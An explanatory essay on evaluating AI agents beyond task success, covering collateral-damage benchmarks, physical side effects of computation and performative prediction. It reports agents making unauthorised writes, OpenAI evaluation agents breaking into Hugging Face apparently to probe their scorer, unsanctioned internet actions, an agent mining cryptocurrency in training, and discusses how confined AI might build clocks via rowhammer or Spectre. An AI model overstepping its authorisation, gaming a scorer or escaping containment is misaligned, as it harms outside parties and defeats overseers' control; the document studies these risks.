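Eleven models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek each attempted every task once, for 2,211 runs in total. They met the goal in 89.2% of runs and caused collateral damage in 15.2%. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% also caused damage. About half of the damaging runs included a write that people outside the workplace could see.

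The 12.8% figure should be interpreted carefully because SABENCH counts every run of its 45 ambiguous tasks as meeting the goal by default. The right response to these tasks is to ask the user, so no writes are authorised. The tasks also have no goal condition, so an agent that forwards the wrong email gets the same credit for the goal as one that asks which email the user meant.

The models made a write before asking in 192 of the 495 ambiguous runs. Those runs account for most of the 252 that met the goal but caused damage. The other 60 came from the 156 tasks with a definite goal, where they made up 4.1% of the 1,477 successful runs (95% interval 2.2% to 6.4%). This rate is the better estimate of how often a finished task hid an unauthorised change, but it isn't an estimate for ordinary office work, because every task contains a trap.

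Those less ambiguous tasks also produced 85 damaging runs in which the agent failed to meet the goal. A success rate would correctly count these runs as failures, but it wouldn't distinguish an agent that gave up from one that emailed the wrong customer before giving up and left a mistake for someone to fix.

Damage rates differed by state structure. Agents caused damage in 22.1% of dependent runs, 21.0% of cross-tool runs, 11.0% of externally reachable runs and 9.4% of independent runs. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports this only as an association, and suggests that linked records give agents more opportunities to overreach.

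But the published rates imply that the difference comes entirely from the ambiguous tasks. Without them, the rates are about 8.6% for dependent tasks, 6.9% for cross-tool, 9.1% for externally reachable and 9.1% for independent, so there is no sign in these figures that linked records led to more damage when the request was clear. Linked records do seem to make agents much worse at noticing that they should ask. When the request was ambiguous, agents wrote before asking 76.1% of the time in dependent tasks, compared with 10.6% in independent tasks.

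### Similar scores, different damage

The results for five of the eleven models show that a high goal rate doesn't always mean little damage, so an evaluator can't rely on the goal rate alone.

| Model | Met the goal | Caused damage | Damage visible outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% | 10.4% |
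| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 differ by half a percentage point in task success but by more than 16 points in damage. A company that compared only their success rates would have almost no basis for choosing between them. Developers have since released newer models, so the ranking is probably out of date, but the same gap could easily exist between the successors to these two.

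Agents can be too cautious. An agent could avoid all collateral damage by asking a question every time, so SABENCH also estimates how often models ask when the request is clear. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the least damaging model, asked questions in 17.3% of the unambiguous tasks, more than any other model. Gemini 3 Flash asked in only 2.6%.

Changing the instructions can shift this balance. In a follow-up test on 115 tasks, the researchers told three of the models to stop and ask before writing to anyone outside the workplace or to anything the user hadn't named. GPT-5.4's damage rate fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, but its goal rate also fell, from 95.7% to 79.1%. The other two models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, showed similar changes. An evaluator who recorded only the goal rate would conclude that the instruction made the agent worse and would probably remove it.

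Asking the models to first list their planned writes lowered their goal rates by less, between 1.7 and 6.9 points. However, it clearly reduced damage only for Qwen 3.5 Plus, from 24.3% to 13.0%.

### Who decides what the user authorised?

SABENCH's results depend on its own list of permissions. In one task, a user asks the agent to reply to a client's complaint about a software fault. An open internal ticket describes the same fault. Four of the eleven models replied and also added a comment to the ticket. SABENCH counts the comment as collateral damage because the user asked only for a reply.

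A support manager might be pleased with that comment, and many human assistants would have added it without asking. A compliance officer might object because the agent changed a record that others rely on, and the user may not know. Both can be right about their own workplace, because overreach depends on the user, the employer's rules and how much the agent has done for that user before. A short request contains little of this information.

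To check SABENCH's boundary, three people who didn't know its verdicts judged 106 possible writes. They reached a clear majority on 78, and that majority agreed with SABENCH on 72. The other 28, more than a quarter of the total, had no clear majority and so were contested or uncertain. In all six disagreements, the majority allowed a write that SABENCH had flagged, so SABENCH is probably somewhat stricter than ordinary opinion.

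People also disagreed with some of the ambiguity labels. They thought the agent should ask in 10 of 13 tasks that SABENCH labels ambiguous and in 8 of 48 that it labels clear. These disagreements matter because ambiguous tasks account for more than half of damaging runs.

The researchers also tried looser definitions of damage. If an agent may make any change to an item it already has permission to edit, the overall damage rate falls from 15.2% to 13.3%. If only writes visible outside the workplace count, it falls to 7.6%. The models keep roughly the same order under each definition, and the large differences between them remain. So the overall rate depends on the definition, but the finding that models with similar success rates can do very different amounts of damage seems fairly robust.

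SABENCH defines collateral damage by whether the user authorised an action, not by how much harm it does. A stray comment and an email to the wrong client both count, although the email could lose the company a customer. If a user authorised something harmful and the agent did it, SABENCH would record no damage. An evaluator who cares about the people affected also needs to check whether the agent's actions harmed them.

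### Other ways to detect extra changes

AppWorld and WorkBench, both from 2024, looked for unwanted changes before SABENCH did. AppWorld has coding agents operate a set of simulated apps. *Task Success Is Not Enough* calls it the closest earlier work because it tests the final state of the apps, whatever route the agent took, and checks for unexpected modifications. WorkBench, a set of office tasks, compares the databases after a run with the one correct outcome for the task, so an extra calendar entry counts against the agent as much as a missing one.

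*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with Thinkingbox, which tests agents on 507 business tasks such as refunds, bookings and insurance claims. The agent talks to a simulated customer, who reveals some details only if asked. A program then extracts the changes from the company's databases and runs checks written for that task. For a refund, the checks might require the right refund and the right order status, with no change to any other customer or item. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the program multiplies the results, so one unwanted change fails the task.

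This makes it much harder for an agent to earn the Thinkingbox score if it does something beyond the task. But it also merges different failures, since an agent that never issues the refund and one that refunds two customers both get 0. SABENCH's separate figures are more useful to someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a live database, while a single strict verdict is convenient for ranking models or as a training reward. Li and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with their verdict as the reward, which raised its success rate from 51.7% to 60.8%.

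Li and colleagues also sorted failed runs by their main visible cause. On average, 10.3% were "wrong state updates", in which the agent successfully made a change but left the records wrong, sometimes while reporting success. About 80% were tool problems, such as the agent carrying on after a failed lookup. Each run got only one label, so some of the tool failures may also have left unwanted changes.

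A success rate from one attempt per task also doesn't show how consistently an agent works. Each model made 20 attempts at every Thinkingbox task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of tasks in all 20 attempts. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of attempts but completed only 17.6% of tasks in all 20, so the models differed much more in reliability than in average success. SABENCH ran each task only once, so it can't measure this.

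| Benchmark | What it examines | Effect of an extra change on the result |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Final state of simulated apps | Fails a check for unexpected changes |
| WorkBench | Final state of office databases | Final state no longer matches the correct one |
| Thinkingbox | Final state and extracted changes, plus the final message in some tasks | Fails the whole task |
| SABENCH | Every successful write in the log | Counts as damage, separately from the goal |

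All four require someone to decide in advance where to look for side effects. Thorough checks are possible because the apps and databases are simulated and the evaluator controls every record. An agent with internet access can change things outside the evaluator's control, including things that belong to people unaware of the evaluation.

### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation's score would have measured how well the agents did on their exercises, but it would not have included the attack. As in ROME's case, the evidence came from outside the score. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI established that its own agents had probably carried it out.

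OpenAI and METR published reports on the incident in August. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. If what they learned helped them, the break-in would have raised their score, so a higher score could have been a sign of worse behaviour.

The agents were being tested on their hacking ability, and many were working at once. An assistant that manages someone's calendar has different instructions and usually far fewer tools. The incident shows that capable agents can cause serious damage outside a test that was supposed to contain them, but one incident isn't enough to estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use.

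The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of runs. A pass rate for the same runs would not reveal those actions, because counting them requires a log. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 14%. The rate also applies only to the tasks, tools and internet access in that test.

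## Physical effects of running a computation

When an agent edits a file or sends an email, the harness can log the action. A computation also affects its surroundings just by running, but software logs rarely capture those effects.

A program is a mathematical object, but running it is a physical process that takes time, draws current, gives off heat and radio waves, and occupies hardware that other programs may need. Engineers can usually ignore the physics because chip designers have worked hard to make it irrelevant. A logic gate, for example, is a small group of transistors whose voltages can vary continuously, but the voltages settle at high or low so quickly that a programmer can treat them as 1 and 0.

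Two experiments show what can happen without that protection. In both, a search process built electronic circuits and judged them only by their outputs.

### A circuit that used unconnected parts

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) sought a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used a chip made of small cells that software can rewire. The task is easy with a clock, but he provided only 100 cells, with no clock or other timing parts, and many people thought it was impossible. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts about 100,000 nanoseconds.

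A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. The search began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output voltage. The score was roughly the difference between the average voltages for the two tones. The search then kept the best string and made 49 new ones by mixing pairs of strings, mostly high scorers, and flipping two or three bits at random. Each test took about five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

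By about generation 4,100, the best circuit made no visible errors. Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones affected its performance. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of those had no connecting path to the output. Holding one of them constant severely degraded the circuit, even though no other cell used the value it computed. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic fields.

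The circuit's performance also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree range that the chip had been exposed to during the search, but made small errors when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations of the search restored perfect performance. Thompson expected similar trouble on a second chip, because nominally identical chips differ slightly, but he tested only one chip in this experiment.

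Each circuit's score depended only on the voltage at a single pin. A circuit that worked through its wiring and one that relied on stray electrical effects would have scored the same if their voltages matched, so the scoring did not favor the first.

### An oscillator that was a radio

An output test can also accept a circuit that doesn't do the job at all. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal. The target frequency was 25 kHz, and the parts were ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. Oscillators normally use a capacitor for timing, but Layzell wanted one that didn't.

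Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so a score based on frequency alone gave the search nothing to improve. Layzell therefore also rewarded stronger output, even if it was only noise. The score was higher when the frequency was closer to 25 kHz and when it varied less across 20 readings, which took two milliseconds in total.

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. But some high-scoring circuits turned out to be amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. These signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score, and the scoring rule could not distinguish a signal the circuit had generated from one it had picked up.

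Some of the working oscillators depended on their surroundings. A few stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had relied on the oscilloscope measuring them for a path to ground, and failed without it.

Better output tests would have caught some of this. A longer measurement would probably have exposed the radios, since an oscilloscope showed that their frequency fluctuated rapidly. Thompson planned to score each circuit on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that the search would favour circuits that worked on all of them. But this only helps with conditions the tester thinks to vary, and few would think of the soldering iron.

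### What timing and power reveal

The evolved circuits picked up unintended signals. Ordinary computers can emit such signals, and an observer can sometimes use these emissions to learn secrets.

The cryptographer Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that the time a computer takes to use a secret key can reveal the key. Some encryption programs do an extra multiplication for each 1 in the key but not for each 0, so the total time depends on the key. Three years later, he and two colleagues showed that a chip's power consumption can also reveal keys. In both cases the encrypted messages were correct, so a tester who checked only them would have found no fault.

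Chatbots have a similar weakness because many of them send a reply piece by piece as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each packet of data. Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested 28 language models for *Whisper Leak* (2025) and found that an observer could often use these patterns to tell whether a conversation was about a particular sensitive subject, without breaking the encryption. Providers can reduce the leak by adding padding of random length, but users can't tell from the reply whether a provider has done so because the padding doesn't change the visible text.

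### Training jobs and the power grid

Physical effects can also matter because of their size. The amount of energy a task uses matters, but so does when a data centre draws its power, because a power grid has to match supply to demand from moment to moment.

To train a large model, thousands of GPUs each process a share of the data, then exchange results before any of them can continue. A GPU runs near its maximum power while computing and can fall close to idle while communicating, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an NVIDIA H100 cuts its power by 80% almost instantly. Because the GPUs work in step, the whole data centre's power demand rises and falls with them.

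*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates the size of the swing. An H100 uses about 700 watts at full power and 100 watts when idle. If 10% of the electricity is lost on the way to the chip, the difference at the grid is

(700 − 100) / 0.9 ≈ 667 watts

As an illustration, if 100,000 GPUs all switched at the same moment, their power draw would swing by 66.7 megawatts every one to ten seconds. Choukse and colleagues say swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts are possible.

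The timing of changes in a computation's power demand matters as well as their size. Parts of a power grid have natural frequencies at which small disturbances can build up, just as small pushes at the right moments make a child on a swing go higher.

| Frequency (cycles per second) | What can oscillate |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Distant parts of the grid joined by long transmission lines |
| 1 to 2.5 | Generators in the same plant or in nearby plants |
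| 7 to more than 100 | Sections of a turbine's shaft, twisting against one another |

In the training job that Choukse and colleagues measured, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, which overlaps the first two ranges. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports that faster fluctuations, of 5 to 30 cycles per second, can occur within the computing phase, so some training jobs might also reach the range of turbine shafts. Answering users' requests causes smaller swings because fewer machines work in sync.

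*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) points out that when a company splits one training job between several sites, the sites' power demand still rises and falls together. The operator of each substation would see only its share of a swing that affects the whole region.

There is good evidence for the power swings, but less for damage. Choukse and colleagues describe an incident in January 2019 in which a faulty power plant in Florida drove oscillations across the grid until the plant's operators took the unit out of service. The source was about 200 MW, within the range they consider possible for training jobs. But it was a generator, not a data centre, and the oscillations caused no serious disruption. *Forced Oscillations* notes a lack of real-world data on how data centres' demand fluctuates, so researchers often have to assume a pattern.

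### Computing nothing to steady the load

Engineers can smooth the swings in power draw without changing the trained model. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this at a 150 MW data centre with 83,000 GPUs. A small program runs alongside the training job and makes the GPUs do meaningless calculations whenever they would otherwise be idle. It backs off when it detects that the training job needs the GPU. The training-related pulses disappeared from the site's power readings, and the job slowed by less than 3%.

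Newer GPUs can also keep their own power above a minimum. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90% of full power on their measured job, energy use rose by 10.5%. Even with this minimum, a 100 MW job could still swing by 20 MW, because a GPU's short peaks can reach 110% of its rated power, and a strict utility might allow only 10 MW. Batteries in the racks can smooth the load without wasting energy on meaningless work, but they cost more and take up space. *EasyRider* proposes a rack power supply that spreads a sudden drop over tens of seconds.

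Suppose two training jobs produce identical models, but only one job uses Meta's dummy calculations. Both would get the same results on an output test. An evaluator who also measures total energy use will prefer the job without the dummy calculations because it uses less electricity, even though that job could disturb the grid. To detect this risk, the evaluator has to record how power changes from one fraction of a second to the next.

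### When data centres left the grid together

One of the largest recorded disturbances began on 10 July 2024, when equipment failed on a transmission line in northern Virginia, where there are many data centres. The line's automatic controls tried several times to restore it, causing six brief voltage drops within 82 seconds. Data centres then switched to backup power, removing about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid.

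The *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, traced most of the loss to a rule in the data centres' protection systems. These systems count voltage drops and, after three within a minute, typically switch the site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third drop and stayed off the grid for hours. None of the drops lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, and the line's protection worked correctly each time.

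A sudden loss of demand leaves a grid with too much power, so its frequency and voltage rise. In 2024 the frequency reached 60.047 Hz, above the normal 60 Hz. NERC didn't consider this dangerous but warned that the risk would grow with the number of data centres.

It happened again on a larger scale on 22 July 2026, when a conductor came loose on another line in the region and about 3,800 MW of demand switched to backup power. In *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, Wharton (2026) calls it the largest such transfer that PJM, the regional grid operator, had experienced. The grid's frequency reached 60.092 Hz. This time the data centres also affected one another. According to PJM, about 2,970 MW switched first, and the resulting rise in voltage caused another 1,099 MW to switch. (These preliminary figures add up to slightly more than the total.) Operators corrected the imbalance within nine minutes,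 with no significant damage to reliability.

Neither event came from swings in the power draw of training jobs, and neither account includes AI's share of the load, so the events are evidence of coupling between the grid and data centres in general. The trouble arose because protection at many sites acted in the same way at once. Each site's protection was meant to keep its computers running, and if it succeeded, users would have noticed nothing in the outputs.

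A PJM official said the data centres were too sensitive and should have stayed connected. Until now, NERC's standards haven't applied to data centres. Six days before the 2026 event, the US energy regulator ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards by the end of the year, but Wharton doesn't expect rules on how large a voltage disturbance a data centre must tolerate until 2027.

### Can a pure function reach outside its output?

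A pure function returns a result that depends only on its input, and changes nothing else. Any real machine that computes one still draws power and gives off heat, so it is not literally true that an AI system confined to computing a pure function could influence the world only through its output, as some people argue. Their argument is more serious if it means that the system could not learn about those physical effects or make use of them.

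*Side-channels*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that information leaks out of a computation, because an observer can time the machine, listen to it or measure its magnetic field, but argues that developers can stop information from leaking in. If a machine correctly computes a deterministic function, the result is the same in a hot room and a cold one, so nothing inside the computation can depend on the room. A system that can't detect its surroundings would also have great difficulty manipulating them deliberately.

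The essay's first condition is that the training data reveal nothing about the subjects developers want to keep from the system, as when a program learns Go only by playing against itself. The second is that the machine running the system gives it no clock, network or source of randomness, and corrects memory errors. The author thinks neither condition holds by default in AI development.

Commenters replied that real machines don't compute functions as cleanly as this. One objection was that computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change the answer. In the usual 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the machine rounds away the 1, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. If a machine splits a long sum between eight processors, the rounding errors can reveal the split. The author answered that such clues reveal little about the outside world.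 A commenter countered that each clue adds a few bits of information about the hardware, and that nobody knows how many bits a capable system would need to find a weakness.

Another objection was based on Spectre, a family of processor flaws that let confined programs read data they shouldn't be able to access. The essay's author replied that these attacks need a clock or a substitute for one. But a program might be able to build a crude clock. One commenter suggested using rowhammer, in which rapid writes to one part of a memory chip flip bits in another, but didn't claim it would work.

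The author also tried to estimate the number of memory errors during training. Large computing clusters see between 0.2 and 20 faults per billion device-hours, and training GPT-3 took one to three million device-hours, so the expected number of faults was at most 0.06. Training jobs have since grown. A job that uses 100,000 GPUs for 100 days takes 240 million device-hours, which at the same rates gives between 0.05 and 5 faults. A large job might therefore receive a few bits this way, but they would be nearly random and carry almost no information about the world.

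The claim that search will exploit leaks doesn't assume that the system understands them. For example, a chess program that learns which positions to explore might share a computer with other programs. If it uses up all the memory, the operating system may shut down one of the others to free some. The chess program can then search further and win more games, so training reinforces whatever led it to use so much memory. None of this requires the chess program to represent the program that was shut down. The example is hypothetical, but each step is ordinary behaviour for an operating system or a learning program.

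Thompson's evolved circuits are the best evidence that a search can exploit the physical effects of running a computation. His search selected circuits that used electromagnetic coupling because the coupling improved their scores, even though nothing in the search represented coupling. However, the search rewired the hardware, and Thompson had deliberately removed the clock that keeps such effects out of digital logic. Training a neural network changes stored numbers, not the chip's wiring. The experiments show that search will use an available physical effect if it improves the score, but not that such effects are available to a program on a well-designed digital computer.

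Blockchains provide some evidence that hardware does not often influence a program's results. Many different computers run the same small programs, called smart contracts, and have to agree exactly on the results. If the hardware often influenced those results, the computers would keep disagreeing. The essay suggests that AI training could be made equally deterministic without noticeably slowing it down, but does not demonstrate this, and coordinating thousands of GPUs is considerably harder than running a smart contract.

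The training method probably matters too. The most common method uses the function's own equations to calculate how to adjust each stored number, so a leak that isn't in those equations doesn't directly contribute to the adjustment. Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning reward actual results, including any improvement caused by a leak, so they seem more likely to produce systems that exploit one.

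Developers can check whether a computation's surroundings affect its result by repeating it on a different machine with different programs running alongside it. If every bit of the result is the same, the differences between the two machines didn't affect it. This check would have exposed Layzell's radios if the second run had been in a room without PCs. It doesn't detect the computation's effects on its surroundings, because both runs draw power and either can leak a key without changing the result.

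Most current AI systems don't meet the essay's conditions. Language models learn about people, computers and viruses from their training text, and agents have clocks and network access because their users want them to. ROME, an agent that mined cryptocurrency during its training, could do so without exploiting a processor flaw because its developers had let it run commands.

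## Effects that depend on users and institutions

An AI system's answers usually have no effect until a person reads them, although the data centre draws power either way. Their effect then depends on whether that person trusts, misreads, ignores or acts on them. The person's response can also change what the system receives next. Suppose a hospital's software predicts a quiet Monday clinic, so the manager moves two nurses to another ward. Patients wait longer, some of them go elsewhere the following week, and the software learns from the attendance figures that Mondays are quiet. A tester who compared each forecast with the attendance would find the software increasingly accurate, even though its forecasts had helped to lower attendance.

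A log of the software's run would not reveal the problem either, because the manager and the patients act after the run has ended. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls a system's immediate outputs "first-order effects" and the longer-term consequences of using it "second-order effects". A benchmark can measure how often an assistant answers correctly, but finding out whether it improves the quality of people's work requires studying those people. According to the paper, arguably the biggest weakness of benchmarks is that they leave out how people interpret an output and what they do in response.

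### Good advice and what people do with it

In a poll in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), 32% of US adults said they had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. A medical exam question includes every relevant symptom, but a person at home has to decide which symptoms to mention.

Suppose a woman has a sudden, severe headache and a stiff neck. She types only that she has a headache, because she blames a new pillow for her stiff neck. The model suggests rest and painkillers. If she had mentioned both symptoms, the same model would have told her to go to hospital. A doctor who judged the reply only by her message might find nothing wrong with it.

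Some invented numbers show how far a test score and a real result can drift apart. Say the model gives the right advice for 95% of complete descriptions and 50% of incomplete ones. If 60% of users describe their symptoms completely, and 80% of those who get the right advice follow it, the share who get the right advice and follow it is

(0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5) × 0.8 ≈ 0.62

This model would score 95% on a benchmark of complete cases. A newer model that scored 100% would raise the real figure only from 62% to 64%, but a model with no more medical knowledge that asked enough questions to complete every description would raise it to 76%. So newer models might help patients a great deal or hardly at all, and the benchmark can't show which. An evaluator would also need a comparison group without the chatbot, because many people would have gone to hospital anyway.

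Chatbots often carry a warning that they can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* points out that people may lack the medical knowledge to check an answer, so it may be more useful to decide whether to ask a chatbot a particular question at all. A general warning doesn't help much with that decision, and it could discourage someone from asking a question that the model would have answered well.

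### Five ways to leave people out

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, trace such omissions to the habit of treating a system as a black box, which students learn on the first day of a computer science course. Research on fairness in machine learning, the subject of their paper, often tries to guarantee that a model treats different groups alike. They argue that fairness is a property of a whole social system, such as hiring or criminal justice, of which a model is only one part, and they describe five "traps" for designers who forget this.

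| Trap | The mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The designer models only part of the system that has to be fair. | A developer tests a risk score without the judge who will use it. |
| Portability | Someone reuses a tool in a social setting that it doesn't suit. | A court adopts an algorithm that an employer used for hiring. |
| Formalism | The designer treats a formula as the full meaning of an idea such as fairness. | A formula compares how many people an employer fires, but the law asks why. |
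| Ripple effect | The designer overlooks how a new tool changes people's behaviour and values. | Defendants may lie in a questionnaire that feeds their risk score. |
| Solutionism | The designer never considers that the best solution may not involve technology. | A court could release people charged with nonviolent crimes without scoring anyone. |

A numerical example illustrates the framing trap. Suppose a risk-scoring tool recommends that judges detain 30% of defendants before trial in each of two groups. Judges follow every recommendation for the first group. In the second group, they detain everyone the tool flags, plus one in ten of the 70% it would release, so they detain 37% of that group. The developer could still truthfully advertise that the tool recommends detention at the same rate for both groups, even though judges detain the second group at a higher rate.

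The formalism trap concerns aspects of fairness that no record of outcomes contains. If two employers each fire one worker, the outcomes are identical, but a dismissal is illegal if the employer's reason was the worker's race. When a hiring test disadvantages a group, its legality in the US also depends on whether the test is necessary for the job and whether the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. Formulas for fairness can also conflict, and mathematics can't settle which one to use. Wrongly passing a job applicant to the interview stage takes an hour of the employer's time, whereas wrongly labelling a defendant as dangerous may keep that person in jail.

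*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applies the same traps to AI safety. It grants that researchers in that field consider ripple effects to some extent, but only "in a narrowly formal manner." That fairly describes the impact measures tested on vases and sushi, which compare states of the world. The objects in those tests don't change their behaviour in response to the robot.

### How much of the setting to include

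Selbst and colleagues accept that a designer can't model everyone who interacts with a tool, and that trying to would lose the benefits of abstraction. They suggest drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social element, such as the risk score and the judge. This still leaves out the police officers who decide whom to arrest and the prosecutors who choose the charges. Since every boundary leaves something out, an omission can't be a mistake in itself.

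*Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions rely on abstraction as much as software does. In an employment office, the caseworker and the data scientist each work from a simplified picture of the other's job, and neither could get much done otherwise. De Troya and colleagues therefore reserve the word "misabstraction" for a description that omits critical context and causes trouble when someone uses it. This seems better than blaming abstraction in general, and it makes a criticism easier to check because the critic has to name the missing fact and explain what would follow from its absence.

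Researchers examined documents in which the Dutch public employment service, UWV, invited companies to build a system for matching jobseekers with work. UWV claimed that standardised data would improve the results, but set no measure of quality or minimum standard. Caseworkers could send feedback about the matches, though it was unclear whether they could see the reasons for them. The specification included no complaints procedure for jobseekers and didn't mention anti-discrimination law. A supplier could have met every written requirement with a system that worked badly for some groups of people.

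The system didn't exist yet, so these risks hadn't harmed anyone. De Troya and colleagues also acknowledge that UWV may have had a complaints procedure elsewhere. A harder problem for their approach is that people often recognise critical context only afterwards. For example, engineers agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of a unit's requirements, presumably because they didn't think it was critical.

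In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) accept much of the criticism of narrow technical work but still defend it. They argue that computing research can measure a social problem, make people state exactly what they mean by it, show what technology can't fix, and draw public attention to an old injustice. Output-only tests can measure a problem well. For example, a tester can send a hiring model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and measure how differently it treats them, without modelling the employer. A difference in treatment is evidence of a problem in the model, but finding no difference would be much weaker evidence that the employer hires fairly.

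### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalized one kind of ripple effect. They call a prediction performative if it influences the thing it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for model settings, written *θ*, that give the lowest average loss on cases drawn from a fixed distribution *D*. The loss is a score for how bad each result is. If predictions are performative, the distribution depends on which model people are using, so Perdomo and colleagues write it as *D*(*θ*). The performative risk is

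PR(*θ*) = the average of *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) over cases *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

where *ℓ* is the loss. The model's settings appear twice, because the model produces the predictions and also helps to produce the cases that will test them. A test on data from before the launch uses the old distribution and misses the second role.

Suppose 1,000 drivers travel between two towns every morning. Road A takes 10 + *n*/50 minutes when *n* drivers use it, and road B always takes 20 minutes. At first 200 drivers use road A, which takes them 14 minutes. A developer tests a navigation app on a handful of drivers from road B. The app sends them down road A, and the developer finds that each saves six minutes. Then all 1,000 drivers install the app, and it sends them all down road A, which now takes 30 minutes.

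| Drivers on road A | Minutes on road A | Minutes on road B | Average for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 200 | 14 | 20 | 18.8 |
| 250 | 15 | 20 | 18.75 |
| 500 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

The recommendation was right for any one driver at the time of the test. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, let *θ* be the number of drivers the app sends down road A, and let the loss be the travel time. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) splits performative risk into the loss under current conditions and the change in loss that the model causes by altering those conditions. For the app that sends everyone down road A, the developer measured only the first part, which is 14 minutes. The second part adds 16 minutes, for a total of 30.

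Developers usually respond to a failure like this by retraining the model on new data. The next day, the app predicts 30 minutes for road A, so it sends everyone down road B. Road A is then empty and would take 10 minutes, so on the third day the app sends everyone back to it. The average trip alternates between 30 and 20 minutes for as long as the app keeps retraining. As with the two shops' pricing programs, each step is reasonable given the latest data.

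Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles down if a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the distribution, and if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means that it curves upward around a single best setting. The app doesn't meet the condition on the loss. If road A was even a second faster in yesterday's figures, the best recommendation based on them is to send all 1,000 drivers there.

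An app that split the drivers evenly would be "performatively stable", because both roads would take 20 minutes and retraining wouldn't change the app. But the 20-minute average would be worse than before anyone had the app. The best possible average is 18.75 minutes, with 250 drivers on road A. That split isn't stable, because road A is then five minutes faster and an app that relied on current times would send more drivers down it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) makes the general point that a stable model can have very poor performative risk, so a developer has to anticipate a model's effects instead of retraining until nothing changes.

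The best arrangement would also do badly on an output-only test. It sends 750 drivers down the slower road, and a tester who compared the recommendations with that morning's travel times would mark all 750 of those recommendations as mistakes.

A model can also reduce its performative risk by making people easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the forecast. Suppose a forecast of 70% makes the true chance 72%, and each ten-point increase in the forecast raises the true chance by one point. A forecast of about 72.2% would be exactly right. But a forecast of 75% has a slightly lower expected squared error, even though the true chance is then only 72.5%, because the exaggeration moves the coin further from 50:50 and so makes it easier to predict. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* calls this steering, and notes that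 a platform could similarly shift what people consume to suit its own objectives.

People sometimes respond to a prediction by gaming it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of bank customers who adjust their finances to get a better credit score. This resembles Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, but the survey warns against treating the two ideas as the same. The drivers in the road example are just following the app's advice, not gaming it.

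The theory is more useful for explaining such failures than for preventing them, because a developer generally doesn't know *D*(*θ*) before launching the model. The theory also assumes that the same model always leads to the same distribution, but drivers who have sat in traffic for 30 minutes may stop trusting the app.

### Costs passed to colleagues

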